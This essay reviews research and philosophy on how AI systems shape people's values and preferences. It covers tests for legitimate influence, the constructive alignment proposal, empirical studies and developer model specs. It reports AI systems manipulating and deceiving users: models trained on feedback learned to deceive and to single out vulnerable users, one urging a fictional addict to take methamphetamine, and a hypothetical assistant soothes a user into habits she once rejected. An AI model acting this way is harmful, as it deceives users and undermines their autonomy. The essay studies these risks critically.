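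They also make a more general argument. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100. Bob's scores are the same, and so are the effects of the AI's actions. Many people think the AI should nudge Diana but not convert Bob. No formula based only on the mathematical structure can give both answers, because that structure is identical in the two cases.

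The miser and the Russian differ in the same way. In each pair, we judge the cases differently because of what the values are or how the person acquired them, and the numbers include neither. A designer could add the missing facts. For example, Bob's new outlook rests on false beliefs, so a system that scored outcomes by what each person would want if their beliefs were accurate could refuse to convert him while still nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out that doing so is a decision about which values count. They also doubt that anybody could include every relevant fact for something as varied as a social media feed.

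Correcting false beliefs is fairly uncontroversial, though, and would deal with many of the most worrying cases. It would not settle whether Pettigrew should adopt or where Fernando's money should go, because they may have no false beliefs to correct. The conclusion is therefore most convincing for changes between two reasonable outlooks.

Carroll and colleagues also prove that once somebody has chosen how to score whole histories, including every change in the person, an engineer can turn those scores into an ordinary reward function by recording the history in the state. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out writing down the right objective, but how to choose the scores remains unsolved. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help friends whose values are changing without a theory of how to do it.

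The model leaves out what people want to become, which friends use as evidence. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity and expects that he will if he spends time with his friend Gail. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions score actions and their results but do not directly score a change from one set of values to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the functions to do so, which would let an assistant distinguish Giang, who welcomes a change in his values, from Bob, who dreads one. This would not be enough, because the young Russian dreaded a change that his older self was content with.

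Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. Kanwal and Tran agree that alignment has no definite answer until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences count. They criticise the model for treating values as a single layer, when social research on alignment distinguishes several. They also think designers should govern an AI's influence on people rather than aim for neutrality, since any system that people use regularly will influence them. Nathan Lambert (2025) mentions a smaller version of the problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. During training, people who label many examples in a row may change their preferences as they go, while the reward model treats each answer as independent of the last. A company could measure this by repeating some early examples at the end of a session, but it would still have to decide which set of answers to train on.

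## Which influences on people's values are legitimate when AI is one of them?

Parents, teachers, friends and advertisers all influence what people care about, and an AI system that someone talks to every day will do the same. Kanwal and Tran point out that some influence is deliberate and welcome, as when schools teach children fairness and self-control, or health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A designer who accepts this needs a way to tell the two apart, and philosophers were proposing tests long before chatbots existed.

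### Wants that shrink to fit

The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to what the person can get, without the person noticing or choosing the change. Someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less does not have an adaptive preference in this sense.

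The late-night viewer may have gradually stopped wanting company and come to prefer videos because nobody they know is awake after a late shift. A recommender that learned this preference perfectly would be serving a want that exists only because of the viewer's working hours.

Martha Nussbaum objected that unnoticed adjustment is often harmless. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off. Her test is whether a preference leads someone to accept less than everybody is entitled to, and her list of entitlements includes bodily safety and education. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years, partly because she saw abuse as a painful but normal part of women's lives. Nussbaum's test explains what is troubling about this case better than Elster's does. However, somebody has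 to write the list, and an AI developer who did so would be overruling users who disagree with it.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is more cautious. Roughly, she considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change if the conditions improved and the person thought it over. She does not assume that people with such preferences cannot choose for themselves. A woman who gives her husband the best food may care about her own health and be choosing the best of the poor options she has.

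An AI could help check Khader's last condition. It could tell the viewer about an earlier shift, or about a group that meets after late shifts. If the viewer tried these and still preferred the videos, there would be much less reason to call the preference adaptive.

### Accepting how a desire developed

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist how it developed, or would not have if they had paid attention to the process. The person must also be minimally rational, not deceiving themselves, and free from influences that prevent reflection, such as hypnosis. A woman brought up to think women subordinate might be content with her values but angry to learn that her teachers had kept certain books from girls. Her contentment would not be enough to make those values her own.

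Ammann's preliminary account also concerns how values change. In her example, Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz, but only Elsa's change is problematic, so the difference must lie in how they came to love it. Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines its course. People have more control if they can notice the change, question it and turn back.

The table shows how these tests apply to three influences. The chatbot belongs to a video company and spends weeks persuading the late-night viewer that late nights matter more than sleep.

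| Test | Reading lessons at school | Car advertising | Persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the want shrink to fit the options? | No, they give the child more options | No, it usually makes people want more | Only if it first cut the viewer off from other company |
| Khader: does the want conflict with flourishing, and would better conditions change it? | No | Rarely | Perhaps, if the lost sleep is harmful |
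| Christman: would the person accept how the want developed? | Most adults would | People would differ | Probably not, once they learned the chatbot's purpose |
| Ammann: did the person determine the course of the change? | Not much | To some extent, since they can look away | Not much, if the persuasion is hidden |

Elster's test detects wants that shrink, so it misses most advertising, which makes people want more. Christman's and Ammann's tests do better with the chatbot but could wrongly reject school, since many children resist reading lessons and have no say in whether to attend. One could defend school by saying that reading will give children more control later, or that they will be grateful as adults, although school helped to form the adults who are grateful.

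A person's self-determination now can also conflict with their self-determination later. The young Russian who arranged to give away his inheritance determined the course of his own life by taking control away from his later self.

### When the influence produces the approval

Carroll and colleagues tell a second version of the story of Alice, who asked her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. In this version, the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is sincerely happy with the assistant, although her earlier self would have been horrified. If her later approval makes the influence legitimate, then any manipulation is legitimate as long as it is thorough enough to make the person approve of it.

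A person's approval of an influence after the fact is only weak evidence that it was legitimate. Suppose that 98% of people approve of a legitimate influence afterwards, and that 90% approve of a manipulative one because it has changed their standards. If the two kinds of influence are equally likely beforehand, a person's approval lowers the chance of manipulation only from 50% to 48%, while regret raises it to 83%. These percentages are invented, but regret will be stronger evidence than approval whenever manipulation usually makes people approve of it.

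An AI could ask for approval in advance, which avoids the circularity. But people often turn down changes they would have been right to accept, as students do with difficult courses. Christman's test suggests instead explaining to the person exactly how the influence worked, giving them time away from it, and then asking whether they approve. Alice would hear that the assistant had soothed her because this raised her satisfaction scores. This would expose manipulation that depends on secrecy, but it would not help if the assistant had changed what she cares about so completely that she no longer minds.

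### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several tests in a proposal they call constructive alignment. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it has to estimate, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints.

| Constraint | Requirement | Example for the late-night viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Do not make the midnight and morning preferences clash more |
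| Reflective endorsement | Limit how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, looking back | Avoid a year that the viewer will wish had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | Limit how far preferences move from where they would otherwise have been | Do not turn an occasional habit into an obsession |
| Epistemic integrity | Do not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference | Do not suggest that lost sleep is harmless |
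| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep more options open when it is unclear what the person wants | Keep it easy to stop watching |

They define reflective endorsement as

dissatisfaction with the whole history, judged by the person's preferences at time T < a chosen limit,

where T is the end of the period. The AI can satisfy this by treating the person well or by changing their preferences until they no longer mind, so the condition has the same weakness as Alice's approval. The result also depends on T. A viewer who gives up late nights might be miserable after a month and glad after a year. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence and suggest that designers could require endorsement over a longer window.

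A less obvious problem is that they count someone as dissatisfied if the person would prefer a "readily available" alternative to what happened. Someone who has adapted their wants to poor options may not be able to think of any alternatives. Vasanti might not have counted as dissatisfied during the years when she thought abuse was normal.

The other constraints are meant to catch such cases, and some would. An assistant that told Alice fast food was good for her would violate epistemic integrity. An assistant that stopped mentioning her health might not, because her beliefs could stay as accurate as before. Bounded influence would then have to rule this out, and applying it requires a baseline, a description of how her preferences would have developed otherwise. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept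 that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, because leaving the person alone may be the worse choice.

The formula for bounded influence also needs work. At each time t, it measures the distance between the person's expected preferences with the AI and under the baseline:

sum of the distances over all times ≤ B, and each distance ≤ δ.

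Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how quickly preferences may shift, but as written it limits how far they can be from the baseline at any moment, so an AI could move them the full δ overnight. The sum also counts lasting shifts more heavily than brief ones. If the system measures preferences weekly, a one-point shift that lasts a year adds 52 points toward the limit B, while a five-point shift that disappears after a week adds only five. A good teacher with a lasting influence would therefore reach B long before a scare campaign whose effects soon fade. And since the formula compares averages, it might register no influence from a feed that was equally likely to turn someone into a zealot for either side.

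These flaws are probably fixable, for example by measuring the change from one week to the next. Kanwal and Tran call their formalism a sketch and leave every limit for others to set. The proposal's main advantage is that it requires designers to state which changes they consider improvements, though it doesn't provide a way to determine whether they are right.

### Learning from approval

Social media experiments show that platforms can influence people without setting out to persuade them. Kanwal and Tran cite one with 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing people's feeds changed the emotions they expressed. The effect was tiny, and the experiment measured mood rather than values. In another experiment they cite, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

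A system that learns from approval may become manipulative without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users in realistic tasks such as supportive conversations and booking travel. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, and one told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week.

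Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. Extra safety training and automated filtering helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others. The study used small models that are now old, and the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so it shows that such training can produce manipulation but doesn't show how often real products manipulate people.

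Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider what happens when a model learns from people who have been learning from it. Suppose an AI averages the beliefs of its users and reports the result. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI, and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence. In the model, N is the number of participants including the AI, and each λ measures how much weight one side gives the other's beliefs. The group becomes permanently confident in a false belief if

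(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users and a weight of 0.2 in each direction, the product is 4, well above the threshold. With weights of 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group eventually finds the truth. Above the threshold, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence never corrects early errors. Having many users does not guarantee this result, because people may give less weight to the opinion of a large group. The model also assumes that nobody ever realises they are hearing their own opinions back.

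Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic such as population decline and consulted an AI authority that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged over 200 rounds on a view near one end of the opinion scale. But the same model played both the people and the authority, the simulated people had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they didn't talk to one another as real people do.

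The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what people wrote. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

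The turning points are suggestive because most other causes would not coincide with an update. But people may have started using the new version for different tasks without changing their values. For example, someone who switches from asking about theology to asking about tax forms has not necessarily become less religious. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments.

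### Signs of regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* treats a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a development project might wrongly come to believe that a forest is scrubland, feel pressured into putting jobs before wildlife, or send an AI-written comment that does not express their position.

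Conversations rarely reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measured the potential for these harms. A language model rated that potential in each conversation from none to severe. Someone who keeps asking an AI whether they are a good person counts as at risk, even if the answers match what they already believe.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any of these problems was concentrated in the conversations where people's values matter most. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

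Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Many of them had sent AI-drafted messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories. Most kept believing them, and some ended relationships or confronted people because of them. The study found no clear cases of distorted value judgements, but it could only have detected them if users had recognised and mentioned the problem in the same conversation.

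Sharma and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate the harm, since people who regret following advice may never come back to say so. That is plausible, but rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the language model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 5,000, those errors alone would account for the whole 0.018%. The researchers found that over 95% of the model's severity ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

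They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings were above average even when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, which is unsurprising because the study used regret as one of the signs of such cases.

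People who have come to believe something false can't know to rate the AI lower for it. Their ratings may also reflect a sincere wish for firm answers, and the study could not show how they would have rated a different reply. On whether AI advice helps people over time, Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, and neither found a clear lasting benefit to well-being.

### What developers ask of their models

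Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts a person's reliance on Claude if they would endorse that reliance on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, which is fine, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take this into account. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, doubts in his essay on idealised values that there is a single authoritative way to work out what a person would endorse.

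Claude usually has to guess what someone would endorse, and a user it has already influenced may approve too readily. Anthropic adds a rule that does not depend on later approval. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. This would rule out the video company's chatbot, which works only while the viewer does not know its purpose. The rule is less useful against flattery, because a model could be comfortable disclosing it.

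OpenAI has reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). Another of the five is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what someone wants.

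OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* gives a reason for this emphasis. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a great many people. This is a serious argument against letting a model judge which of a user's preferences are adaptive. But a model can also influence people by following their instructions. Someone who asks for a verdict on their marriage and gets one has received exactly what they intended, and the verdict can still influence them.

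The two approaches may differ less in practice than their wording suggests. If the late-night viewer asks for another video, a model following Anthropic's rule would consider whether the viewer would endorse the habit. A model following OpenAI's might remember that the viewer complained about lost sleep last week and mention the time. Neither rule makes clear how often the model should raise the issue, or what it should do when the viewer tells it to stop.

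In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. He finds the new version of the spec similar to the old one, which he thought was solid.

### Does training achieve it?

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the updated Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters.

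Sharma and colleagues tested part of Anthropic's training process, a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best. This selection barely changed how common disempowering answers were. That is better than the users' ratings might have suggested, but it also means this preference model would do little to discourage such answers.

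The test exposed a problem with measuring respect for autonomy. The language model that graded the answers sometimes graded identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". Training on those grades could teach a model to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Anthropic has reported more encouraging results for alignment training in general. Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that teaching older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost eliminated their own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved test scores but made no difference in separate audits. Explaining the reasons for a rule may therefore work better than training a model on examples of it.

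Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, were later more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May report, whose experiments also included training that failed to generalize. But the two reports give little reason to assume that a model that respects people's choices in a test will also do so in its hundredth conversation with a lonely user.

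Both reports concern how models behave, but a rule about what users would endorse also needs evidence about users. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations, and suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users. A company could randomly assign consenting users to different versions of an assistant, then ask them months later which advice they followed and whether they are glad they did. It should ask once users have spent a few weeks without the assistant, and give more weight to regret than to praise.
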